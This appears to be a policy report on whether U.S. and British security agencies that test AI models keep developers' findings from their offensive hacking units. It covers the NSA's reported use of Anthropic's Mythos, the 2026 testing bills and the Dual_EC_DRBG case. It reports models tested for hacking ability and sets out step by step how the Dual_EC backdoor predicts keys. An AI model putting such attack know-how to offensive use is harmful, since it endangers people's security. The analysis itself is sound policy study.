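In October 2019 the NSA created a Cybersecurity Directorate under Anne Neuberger. This partly reversed NSA21 by giving the defensive mission its own head again. But the agency said the directorate would bring foreign intelligence and cyber defence together, and it did not restore the old separation between them.

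The new directorate soon got a valuable flaw fixed. In January 2020 Microsoft repaired a serious weakness in how Windows checks digital certificates and publicly credited the NSA with reporting it. An attacker could have used the weakness to make malicious software look as if it came from a trusted company. Outsiders can't tell how often the agency keeps such flaws secret, so they can infer little about its usual practice from one disclosure.

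The directorate's second head, Rob Joyce, had previously run Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's main hacking unit. He could tell network owners from experience what stopped an intruder. Nothing suggests that he misused what companies told him, but his move from attack to defence shows how little separates the two sides, and someone who has read companies' findings could presumably move the other way.

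The AI Security Center, which Nakasone announced in September 2023, is part of this defensive organisation. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, it was to develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks for the secure adoption of AI in national security agencies and the defence industry. The Record's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* reported that it would also draw on foreign intelligence. Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, told a conference in 2024 that the centre could help protect companies' intellectual property and defend models against improper use, according to the 315th Airlift Wing.

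The centre became the Super Intelligence Security Center sometime between May and October 2026. (The NSA's October press release also uses a new name for CAISI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) On the NSA centre's web page, the agency lists defensive tasks, such as countering vulnerabilities and promoting good practice, and promises to bring "a hacker mindset to defense". The centre is listed as part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies.

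A developer that deals with this centre is therefore talking to defenders. But in October 2024 President Biden told the centre to develop classified tests of how much AI models could help with offensive hacking. The results would also be useful to the agency's operational units.

### One commander for the NSA and Cyber Command

Each head of Cyber Command has also led the NSA since the command began work in 2010. Supporters say this speeds up decisions. The two organisations often have different aims for the same foreign network. The NSA may want to keep listening to it, while the command may want to shut it down. A single leader can choose between these aims without a long dispute between agencies.

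In December 2016 President Obama changed his mind and said the NSA and Cyber Command should have separate leaders. But the law he was signing at the time barred a split until the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs certified that it would not unacceptably weaken Cyber Command. Pentagon officials tried again to split the leadership in the last weeks of President Trump's first term, but failed. In December 2025 Trump picked one officer, Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, for both jobs.

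The official who decides which models are covered under Executive Order 14409 therefore also commands military hackers who could use them. This weakens promises that exclude only intelligence agencies, like the one OpenAI reported, because the same official could be barred from using a model in one job and free to use it in the other.

### Britain's public-facing defenders

Britain reorganised its cyber defence in the same year as NSA21 and made it more visible. The NCSC opened in October 2016, replacing GCHQ's information security arm and taking in several other bodies. It has offices in central London, publishes advice for households and helps companies that have been hacked. The National Cyber Force, which GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence set up in 2020 with help from the foreign intelligence service, MI6, now handles much of Britain's offensive cyber work.

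A company that reports a flaw to the NCSC deals with people who work full-time on defence, but the NCSC is legally part of GCHQ, and its head reports to GCHQ's director. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets an intelligence service use information it obtained for one of its functions in carrying out any of the others, which is close to the opposite of a purpose limit. The NCSC's separate name and office make it easier to approach, but they don't stop GCHQ's hackers from using what the NCSC learns.

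The NCSC made companies a narrower promise in a 2023 agreement with the ICO, the data protection regulator. It agreed not to pass the ICO anything an organisation had told it in confidence without first seeking that organisation's consent. Companies wanted this because they feared fines. A developer could ask for a similar promise about sharing information with GCHQ's operational units.

### The NSA's use of Mythos

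The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos models is the best-reported recent case of one AI system serving both defence and attack. Most public information about it comes from anonymous sources.

In April 2026, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cited two unnamed sources who said the agency was using Mythos Preview. About 40 organisations had access at the time, and Anthropic had named only 12. Axios could not establish how the NSA was using the model, but found that other users were mostly scanning their own systems for flaws. Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

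In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive hacking and that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026), the engineers were helping staff use the model and adapt it for "specialized applications". The newspaper's sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. They did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations or only with customisation and setup. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) noted that neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement.

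Other outlets repeated the story with different degrees of confidence. Semafor wrote that the NSA was apparently using the model for offensive purposes, while Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) described its use in offensive missions as still unconfirmed. Curry's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (2026) reported that the agency first ran the model on its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and had now begun to explore offensive use. These articles all draw on the same Financial Times report, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

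There was also evidence of defensive use. Later in June, a US official said that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). The NSA's defensive mission requires finding such flaws before a foreign agency does, which is a good reason for the agency to want the model.

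In August the New York Times, citing current and former officials, reported that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally for both missions. Defense One recounts that the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and the model's ability to find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The second task could still be an evaluation, especially if the agency used copies of foreign systems. But a hacking team also needs a list of weaknesses in a real Iranian network before breaking into it.

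Later that month, the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on the record that the NSA wanted access to "all the models". He did not say which ones it already used or whether any developer had given it an unreleased system. He added that people would check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. Surveillance law mainly restricts how the agency handles information about Americans, so a lawful operation against a foreign network could still use a flaw that a developer had reported so that it would be fixed.

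Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, confirmed that Anthropic had worked proactively to supply the intelligence community and had built custom models for national security customers, with intelligence analysis among the uses. The public record also establishes that the NSA wants as many models as it can get. The reports of embedded engineers and work on foreign networks come from unnamed sources, though two newspapers reported offensive or exploratory work of this kind two months apart.

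### What Anthropic agreed to

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk but exempted the company's supply to the NSA from its ban, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved continued supply, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. One reason was that intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Mythos could run on older chips.

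The contract was still being finalised when that report was published. It reportedly included a clause barring the model from processing Americans' data and left out the "any lawful use" wording that had derailed Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon. The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for agreements with other companies.

If the final contract kept that clause, Anthropic got a real use restriction from an intelligence agency, which is more than the published testing agreements contain. But the clause may do little to prevent offensive use of a flaw, because a model can examine Windows for weaknesses without processing any American's data. If the NSA then keeps a weakness secret so that it can hack a foreign ministry, Americans who use Windows stay exposed, and the agency may still have complied with the clause. Curry does not say whether the agency told Microsoft about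 anything it found.

The episode does not show that the NSA broke a promise. Anthropic supplied the model and reportedly sent its own engineers to help, and the two exceptions it had sought from the Pentagon did not cover hacking foreign governments. The episode also does not show that the agency used a bug report it had received for defence to carry out an attack.

The NSA case shows how close defensive and offensive uses can be. By Curry's account, the agency went from scanning its own systems to exploring offensive work within about two months of the first public report of access. An information barrier would have to be in place before a model or finding arrives, because staff may discover its offensive value very quickly. The public learned about the work from leaks.

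If the embedded engineers help both defenders and hackers, they could carry techniques between the two groups even if the groups share no documents. The engineers may also see how the agency uses the model, which could help Anthropic detect misuse. But their security clearances would probably stop them from telling most of their colleagues at Anthropic.

### The June 2026 directive

On 5 June 2026, around the time of the Financial Times report, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), it gave the NSA and other bodies tasks with deadlines. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the aim is to get the most advanced models from several vendors to soldiers and intelligence staff quickly.

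The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that agencies must adopt these models "without delay" and that vendors may not disable systems that soldiers depend on. The ban addresses commanders' worry about losing a tool during an operation, but it may also remove one of the few ways a developer can respond to a breach of contract. If the NSA used a model for something the contract excluded, the developer might have to leave the model running while disputing that use.

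A developer that bargains hard for restrictions may also risk losing its agreements with agencies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) advises that agency heads must end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" is inconsistent with administration policy. The phrase is vague enough that a company might wonder whether repeated objections to offensive use would count.

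The directive also requires rigorous testing, which Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats as a departure from earlier guidance. Small Wars Journal instead describes a general shift from caution towards speed. Both readings are plausible, but the testing requirement does little to protect a developer's findings. It is meant to ensure that the government's AI systems are secure and reliable, and they can be both whether they are used for defence or attack.

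### The NSA's case for keeping the missions together

The NSA argues that its spies make its defenders better. An agency that reads foreign hackers' messages can learn which flaws they are exploiting and warn the owners of vulnerable networks. Its own hackers also know which defences slow them down. According to The Canary, a source close to Anthropic made a similar argument for the company's work with the agency, telling the Financial Times that the "best way to build a good defence is to build a good attack".

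Scarce talent is another argument for keeping defence and attack in one agency. Few people can find serious flaws in an operating system or break modern encryption, and some of them would not take a purely defensive job. Splitting the agency could leave the new defensive body with weaker staff and less intelligence about threats.

These are good reasons for offensive staff to help defenders, but much weaker reasons for defenders to pass on what developers tell them. The agency's hackers don't need to read a developer's unpatched exploit to explain how foreign spies break into power companies. The agency could therefore have a one-way barrier that lets intelligence and expertise reach the defensive side but keeps outsiders' findings there.

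The barrier would make some defensive work harder. Defenders who find an intruder in an American network may need the intelligence side to trace where the attack came from, and the details they share may include a flaw. To allow for this, the barrier could cover only findings that developers and researchers supply, and let the defensive side share traces of a real intrusion.

### What a real barrier would require

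Separate job titles would not be enough. A barrier inside the NSA would need at least the four kinds of separation in this table.

| Separation | What it would require | The NSA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Nobody responsible for hacking supervises the people who receive findings or can order them to share. | The Cybersecurity Directorate has its own head, but the director oversees both missions and Cyber Command. |
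| Networks | Findings sit on a system that operational staff can't open or search, and someone outside both missions reviews the access logs. | The agency has a centre for working with companies, but its internal access rules are mostly secret. |
| Budgets | The defensive side can pay for its own specialists, tools and computing. | Congress funds much of the defensive work through a separate programme, though the missions share facilities and expertise. |
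| Careers | Testing staff don't depend on operational managers for promotion, and wait before moving to an operational job. | Staff can move between the missions, as Joyce did. |

Separate networks are the easiest of these to check through the access logs. Separate budgets matter because if the defensive side has to borrow the hackers' best model or a rare specialist, it may feel obliged to offer something useful in return.

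The barrier's weak point is still the director, who could order a finding moved across it even if every employee respected it, and who might have a legitimate reason to do so during a crisis. The rules could require a written order, a copy to an official outside the agency, and notice to the developer as soon as secrecy allowed. But the director would still be choosing between two missions while responsible for the success of both. The 2013 review group wanted to remove this conflict by taking the defenders out of the agency.

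## Placing AI evaluators in civilian or security agencies

A developer can keep its findings somewhat separate from the NSA's hackers, without any reorganisation, by sharing them with a civilian agency that has never had hackers, such as CAISI. How much this protects the developer depends on what the agency may do with the findings and who directs its staff.

### What a civilian agency changes

NIST's legal mission is measurement and standards, and it has no authority to spy. A CAISI employee who used a developer's exploit against a foreign ministry would therefore be breaking the law, while an NSA employee might be authorized to do it. But NIST's mission doesn't generally stop CAISI from passing the exploit to the NSA. CAISI's duties are also easy to change, because Congress had not written them into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. In June 2026, the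 House science committee passed a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

NIST scientists usually publish their work and can collaborate with outsiders more easily than the NSA can, although CAISI (now abbreviated CAISSI) has stopped releasing its test findings. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about realistic chemistry that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Scale AI developed it with CAISI under a CRADA and tested about 30 leading models, which mostly answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale withholds the questions so that developers can't train models on them, but the results are public. A similar project inside the NSA would probably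 need chemists with security clearances, which normally require American citizenship.

The Freedom of Information Act applies to both the NSA and NIST, but a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, and it can refuse even to confirm that a record exists. NIST has no such general exemption, so a developer or journalist who asked CAISI which agencies had received a set of test results would have some chance of an answer. The act also lets CAISI withhold confidential business information, so a competitor couldn't easily use a similar request to get the test results.

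### What a security agency offers

The NSA already has staff and facilities that CAISI would need years to build. Its cleared staff can read intelligence about how foreign hackers work and design tests around those methods. A civilian tester might watch a model reproduce a technique that Chinese intelligence relies on without realising that it mattered. The NSA's hackers can also judge whether a model's success in a simulation would carry over to a well-defended network. Its buildings are designed to keep foreign spies out, which would help protect model weights if a developer handed them over.

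CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, made the case for the intelligence agencies in May. In Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), he argues that the NSA has the government's best computing talent and must have "access to the most capable hacking tools". He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department. His argument is a persuasive reason to let the NSA use advanced models but a weaker reason to let it run the safety tests, because the agency could buy or license a model without also receiving the developer's unpatched exploits. By calling the models hacking tools, he also makes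 clear that he has uses besides testing in mind.

### The 2026 contest over testing

By the time Himes spoke, Commerce officials and national security aides were already fighting over who would evaluate models. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* quotes one person familiar with the dispute who called it a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed a large evaluation centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. National security officials argued that intelligence agencies, rather than a standards body, should examine models that could independently find and exploit flaws.

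Commerce's best counter-argument was that CAISI had a head start in building the expertise and infrastructure for testing, as the national security publication Lawfare noted. But the same month, CAISI took down its web announcement of new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, reportedly because of White House sensitivity. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* interpreted plans for the order as a sign that the administration wanted the intelligence agencies to lead.

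Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA much of what its supporters wanted, but did not create a new centre. The White House's text of the order has the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work on the classified benchmark and requires them to consult Commerce through NIST. The consultation was added late; BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, found that the May draft had left out the commerce secretary. The signed order also cut the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30.

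In practice, the NSA now decides in secret which models have dangerous hacking abilities, while CAISI manages the voluntary agreements and tests models for a wider range of risks. Their work overlaps on hacking, so a developer may end up submitting the same model to both.

Commerce kept its power over exports, and ten days after the order it imposed the controls that took Anthropic's models offline. Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter behind the dispute, and that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit. A developer that chooses CAISI to avoid the NSA's hackers still gives its findings to a department that can stop it from selling a model.

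CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, lasted four days as its head in April. In a letter to Lutnick, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) said many people blamed Burns's departure on the administration's hostility to his former employer. Burns's successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and some people think it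 could bring CAISI more money and attention. Critics fear that politics will influence CAISI's findings.

For a developer worried about offensive use, who manages the evaluators matters more. Cairncross's office had proposed putting the evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the current director, Jay Clayton, became the White House's AI czar in October and now also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. CAISI's testers still work for a civilian department, but intelligence officials have more influence over their managers than they did in May.

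### Three proposals for who should test

Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants to make NSA access compulsory through the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in the House, would put oversight under a Commerce official. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would keep the executive order's system but add outside assessors.

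| | Warner bill | FRONTIER Act | Federation's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | The NSA's AI Security Center | Private organisations licensed by Commerce | Federally funded research centres chosen by the Defense Department |
| What the developer provides | The model and its weights, at least 21 days before release | Unredacted records and assessments, for the largest developers | Early access under the voluntary order |
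| Main penalty | At least $100,000 a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | None |
| Limit on offensive use | None | None in the sponsors' summary | Neither main recommendation adds one |
| Status | S. 5061, introduced 21 July; no cosponsors or further action by August | H.R. 9925, introduced 23 July; still in committee in September | Published 9 October |

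#### The Warner bill

The main advantage of Warner's approach is that a careless developer couldn't opt out of testing. The NSA could test every qualifying model in its own secure facilities. Operators of power grids and similar services could also use a test-bed run by the agency to try models against their systems before the models are released.

The bill would also separate some powers that the executive order gives to the NSA. A board inside NIST, with members from several agencies and outside experts, would develop the process for judging which capabilities are dangerous. NIST's director would decide whether a developer had broken the access rule and refer violations to the Attorney General. The developer would then have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. The daily fine would apply while the model is on sale without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance", so a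 slow response from the agency could increase the total fine.

The bill doesn't limit what the NSA may do with a model once it has the weights, or require the agency to delete them. The NSA would also have to open the test-bed to other federal agencies that pay their share of the cost, and the bill doesn't exclude agencies that carry out hacking operations.

The bill does limit how information travelling the other way can be used. In a pilot programme, the NSA would share intelligence with AI companies, which could use it "solely" to deal with malicious foreign activity against the supply chains of AI models that the government buys. The companies would also have to follow rules on handling, audit and disclosure. Congress could similarly restrict the NSA to using the models it receives solely to measure their risks and help fix flaws. Without such a clause, the bill would give the agency's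 operational units a legal route to models that developers had refused to supply to them.

#### The FRONTIER Act

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors for the bill, three from each party, including Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent verification organisations. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire such an organisation. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the commerce secretary, who could restrict it.

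The best argument for this kind of civilian control is that a developer could see and contest the government's reasons. An emergency order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which would make a private request to pause such a model harder to enforce.

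The bill would also keep most testing out of government hands, so the NSA would have fewer chances to read the results. But the Under Secretary would receive reports of serious safety incidents, some of which might describe an attack method, and the summary lists no ban on sharing them with intelligence agencies. To be licensed, verifiers would have to show independence from the AI industry, but they would not have to disclose contracts with intelligence agencies. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so a verifier would not have to count a lawful NSA operation as a catastrophic risk.

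The Under Secretary would not be especially independent either, because the commerce secretary would appoint this official and could presumably dismiss them as quickly as the administration removed Burns.

#### Federally funded research centres

The federation objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The Brennan Center points out that government testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is, and that 30 days is a short time to resolve the disagreement.

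Under the federation's proposal, the Defense Department would choose assessors from the research centres it already funds. Candidates include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on AI companies for funding. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for the government. The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and expense.

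Having research centres assess the findings is a good way to check the NSA's technical judgement but a poor information barrier, because the centres, though independent of the developers, work closely with the agencies. The Center for Communications and Computing has done codebreaking research for the NSA for decades, so a finding about encryption sent there would reach some of the people best able to exploit it. A developer could ask the government to choose a centre with no operational work in the same field and to impose a cooling-off period on its assessors.

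### Britain's civilian institute

In 2023, Rishi Sunak's government created what is now Britain's AI Security Institute within a civilian department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute's budget is about eight times CAISI's, so it can hire more of its own specialists and has less need to borrow them from intelligence agencies.

Even so, the institute has had close ties to those agencies throughout. The director of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute. When the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, it also announced a team to study criminal misuse of AI jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and domestic security. GCHQ staff also see the results through the institute's work with the NCSC.

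British law makes it hard for the institute to promise secrecy from GCHQ. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone disclose information to the intelligence services to help them do their work, without breaching a duty of confidence. An official could therefore give GCHQ a developer's exploit even if the institute had agreed to keep it confidential. The developer might never find out, because Britain's freedom of information law doesn't apply to GCHQ and exempts information that other departments receive from GCHQ.

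The British arrangement is still useful. The institute has published detailed test results, and a developer can discuss a model's risks with staff whose main job is research. But a developer that wants to keep an attack method from GCHQ needs to withhold it from the institute too.

### When other agencies' staff join the tests

Visitors from other agencies reduce the protection that a civilian agency offers, but don't eliminate it. Suppose 15 CAISI testers each have a 1% chance per year of carrying a method into operational work, because they have no hacking colleagues, while each NSA visitor has the 5% chance used earlier. With the CAISI testers alone, the chance that at least one carries the method over is about 14%. Adding five NSA visitors raises it to 33%, compared with 64% for a team of 20 NSA testers. On these invented but plausible figures, the civilian agency still cuts the risk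 by about half, and the visitors account for most of the remaining risk despite being a quarter of the team.

A developer should therefore ask who will attend a test as well as which agency is running it. The agreement could entitle the developer to a list of participants and their home agencies, and let it object to anyone from an operational unit. CAISI may not always be able to provide the full list, because some participants' names or jobs are secret, but it could at least say how many people will come from intelligence agencies.

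NSA staff could also write realistic hacking tasks and explain which defences a test network should have, leaving CAISI to run the tests alone. The NSA's director would need some results to decide whether a model was covered under the executive order, but a score on each task might be enough. CAISI would keep the commands and exploits to itself. If a result looked wrong, a few NSA defenders could inspect the records under the same restrictions as CAISI's testers.

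## The Dual_EC_DRBG case: NSA influence over a civilian standards body

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has relied on the NSA's advice about encryption since the 1970s. In 2006, NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had designed and whose output it could probably predict. Like CAISI today, NIST was a civilian agency with no hackers of its own, but its staff didn't know enough about the mathematics behind the generator to judge what the NSA told them.

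### How the generator works and how to predict it

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess. A computer gathers a little randomness from physical events and uses a pseudorandom number generator to expand it into the random-looking numbers it needs. It uses some of these numbers as secret keys and sends others openly, for example when it starts a secure connection to a website. An eavesdropper who can work out the secret numbers from the public ones can decrypt the messages, even if the cipher is strong.

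Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that satisfy a particular equation, with a rule for adding any two of them to get another. Adding s copies of a point P gives sP. Computing sP is quick, but no published method can recover a 256-bit s from P and sP in a practical amount of time.

The standard gives two public points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s, called its state. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe how it uses the points:

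- The output is the x-coordinate of sQ without its first 16 bits, which leaves 30 bytes.
- The next state is the x-coordinate of sP.

The weakness is that whoever chose the points P and Q could easily know the number d for which P = dQ. Such a number always exists, but an outsider who has only P and Q can't feasibly calculate it. The designer could pick a secret number e, publish Q = eP, and calculate d as the inverse of e.

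Someone who knows d and sees one complete output can predict the rest in four steps:

1. The attacker tries all 2^16, or 65,536, possibilities for the missing bits. One of them gives the true x-coordinate of sQ, and the curve's equation then gives the point. (Two mirror-image points share that x-coordinate, but both lead to the same result.)
2. The attacker multiplies the point by d. Because P = dQ, this gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP.
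3. The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state.
4. The attacker uses that state to compute the next output and compares it with what the computer sends. A match identifies the right candidate, and the attacker can then calculate every later number, including keys, until the computer mixes in new randomness.

Either of two small changes would have prevented this. The designers could have produced Q by a public method that left nobody knowing d, or they could have made the generator output fewer bits. If it had dropped 128 bits instead of 16, the attacker would have had to try 2^128 candidates.

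The attack is also practical. Bernstein and colleagues helped test it in 2014 on software that secures web connections, replacing the standard's points with their own because the original d isn't public. Against one version of BSAFE, a software library from RSA Security, a small research cluster needed at most 2.5 seconds. Other software revealed fewer useful bits, and the attack took one to three hours.

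### How NIST came to approve it

NIST had no cryptographers when it sought its first encryption standard in 1973, so the NSA evaluated the proposals. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) reports that an internal NSA history later confirmed the agency had pushed for a 56-bit key instead of the 64-bit key IBM wanted. The shorter key had 1/256 as many possible values.

Congress tried to make NIST more independent with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made it responsible for standards on civilian government systems but also directed it to use the NSA's technical advice. Two years later, the agencies signed a memorandum of understanding that created a working group with three members from each. Either side could take a dispute to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and Kostyuk and Landau think the defense secretary would almost certainly have won. So the memorandum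 gave the NSA more control than Congress seems to have intended, despite the equal membership.

NIST had worked differently in the late 1990s, when it held a public competition for a new encryption standard, AES. Researchers from around the world attacked one another's designs. The NSA did not enter, and a Belgian design won.

Dual_EC_DRBG did not get that kind of scrutiny. The NSA first took it to two other standards bodies, ANSI and ISO, whose fees or membership rules kept out most academics. NIST based its own work on theirs. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who co-wrote the standard, wrote in a draft section on this type of generator that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from people including "the NSA guys".

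In October 2004, Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had blocked a safer way of generating Q and that he was not allowed to discuss that method publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not seen why this mattered.

Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom had discovered the possible back door by January 2005 and applied for a patent on ways to exploit and prevent it. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* concludes from the patent's history that the NSA knew of the problem by 2005 at the latest. By Kelsey's account, the agency responded that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way. It said that it needed NIST to certify existing devices that used those points, but that other users could reasonably generate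 their own.

NIST added instructions for generating different points, but recommended against it. Another clause allowed certification only with the NSA's points, so a company that sold to the federal government had a strong reason to keep them. NIST published the standard in June 2006 with Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four approved generators. Dual_EC_DRBG was extremely slow, and researchers in Norway and the Netherlands had already shown that its output was not properly random.

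In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible back door at a cryptography conference. NIST kept the generator, replying to one critic that it had "no evidence" that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. But a designer who had kept those numbers would have left no evidence in the published points. NIST should instead have asked whether someone could have planted a back door, as Kelsey later acknowledged.

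### What the Snowden documents revealed

On 5 September 2013, the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described an NSA programme to influence encryption standards and insert weaknesses into commercial products. The Times wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST soon advised people to stop using the generator and withdrew its approval in April 2014.

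Dozens of commercial software libraries still offered Dual_EC_DRBG in 2013, and RSA Security's BSAFE library used it by default. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the algorithm BSAFE's preferred random number generator. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed algorithm.

The mathematics proves that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret key, d, to the generator. Kelsey's statements and NIST's correspondence establish that the NSA provided the design, and Johnson's email is good evidence that it opposed a safer version. But nobody outside the agency has published d, a document recording that the agency kept it, or a message decrypted with it. We can therefore only infer that the NSA intended to exploit the generator. The inference is strong because the agency appears to have opposed a change that would have removed the danger,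 and it reportedly paid to spread the generator, which had little to recommend it apart from the possible secret key.

Richard George offered a more innocent explanation in 2014. He had been technical director of the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive side, when NIST adopted the standard. He said the agency wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and told NIST that others could use different points. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the NSA has not publicly explained the ban on certifying other points, the instruction to Johnson or the payment to RSA. In 2015 the agency's research director, Michael Wertheimer, called its failure to drop support for the generator "regrettable", without admitting to a back door.

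If the NSA did keep d, its defensive staff either didn't know or didn't tell NIST. Either way, their recommendation would not have been a good reason for NIST to trust the design. A developer dealing with the agency's defensive side today faces the same problem.

### Juniper

Only someone who knows d should be able to use this kind of back door, but an intruder who can change the software can replace the points with a pair whose d they know. This happened to Juniper, an American maker of networking equipment. Kostyuk and Landau write that Juniper included Dual_EC_DRBG in its NetScreen devices, apparently at the Defense Department's request. According to a Bloomberg report they cite, hackers linked to the Chinese government changed the generator's parameters in 2012. This could have let them read traffic that customers sent through Juniper's encrypted connections.

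Juniper had said it used its own points rather than the NSA's, so the hackers exploited the design rather than stealing the agency's secret. They might have planted a different back door without the generator. But the design let them plant one by changing a constant, which is easier to overlook than new code that copies out keys.

The case shows why it is risky to assume that only the NSA can exploit a particular weakness. Even if the agency keeps the secret number safe, someone else may find another way to exploit the same design.

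### The 2014 review and NIST's reforms

NIST's main advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), asked seven outside experts to examine how NIST made its cryptographic standards. They included Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, and Vint Cerf of Google, who helped design the internet. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) reported that the experts blamed NIST's limited expertise and its excessive trust in the NSA.

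VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) drew on the experts' individual reports. The committee accepted that NIST should keep consulting the NSA, but wanted NIST to be able to assess the agency's advice and reject it. Rivest went further and proposed that the two agencies put all their communications about standards in writing and make them public.

NIST could not simply stop consulting the NSA because, as NIST explains, the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 directs it to consult other agencies, including the NSA, to promote coordination and avoid conflicting standards. The law does not require NIST to follow their advice. Access Now, a digital rights group, objected that the NSA's surveillance mission conflicts with developing strong encryption. That is a reasonable objection to giving the NSA control, but a weaker one to consulting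 it, because its staff may know of a flaw that nobody else has found.

NIST published its revised process in 2016. Kostyuk and Landau describe two changes that bear directly on Dual_EC_DRBG:

- NIST accepts proposed contributions to a standard only in writing, which leaves a record of who suggested each change.
- If the NSA or another agency helps design a standard, NIST names that agency, though it may not be able to name the individuals.

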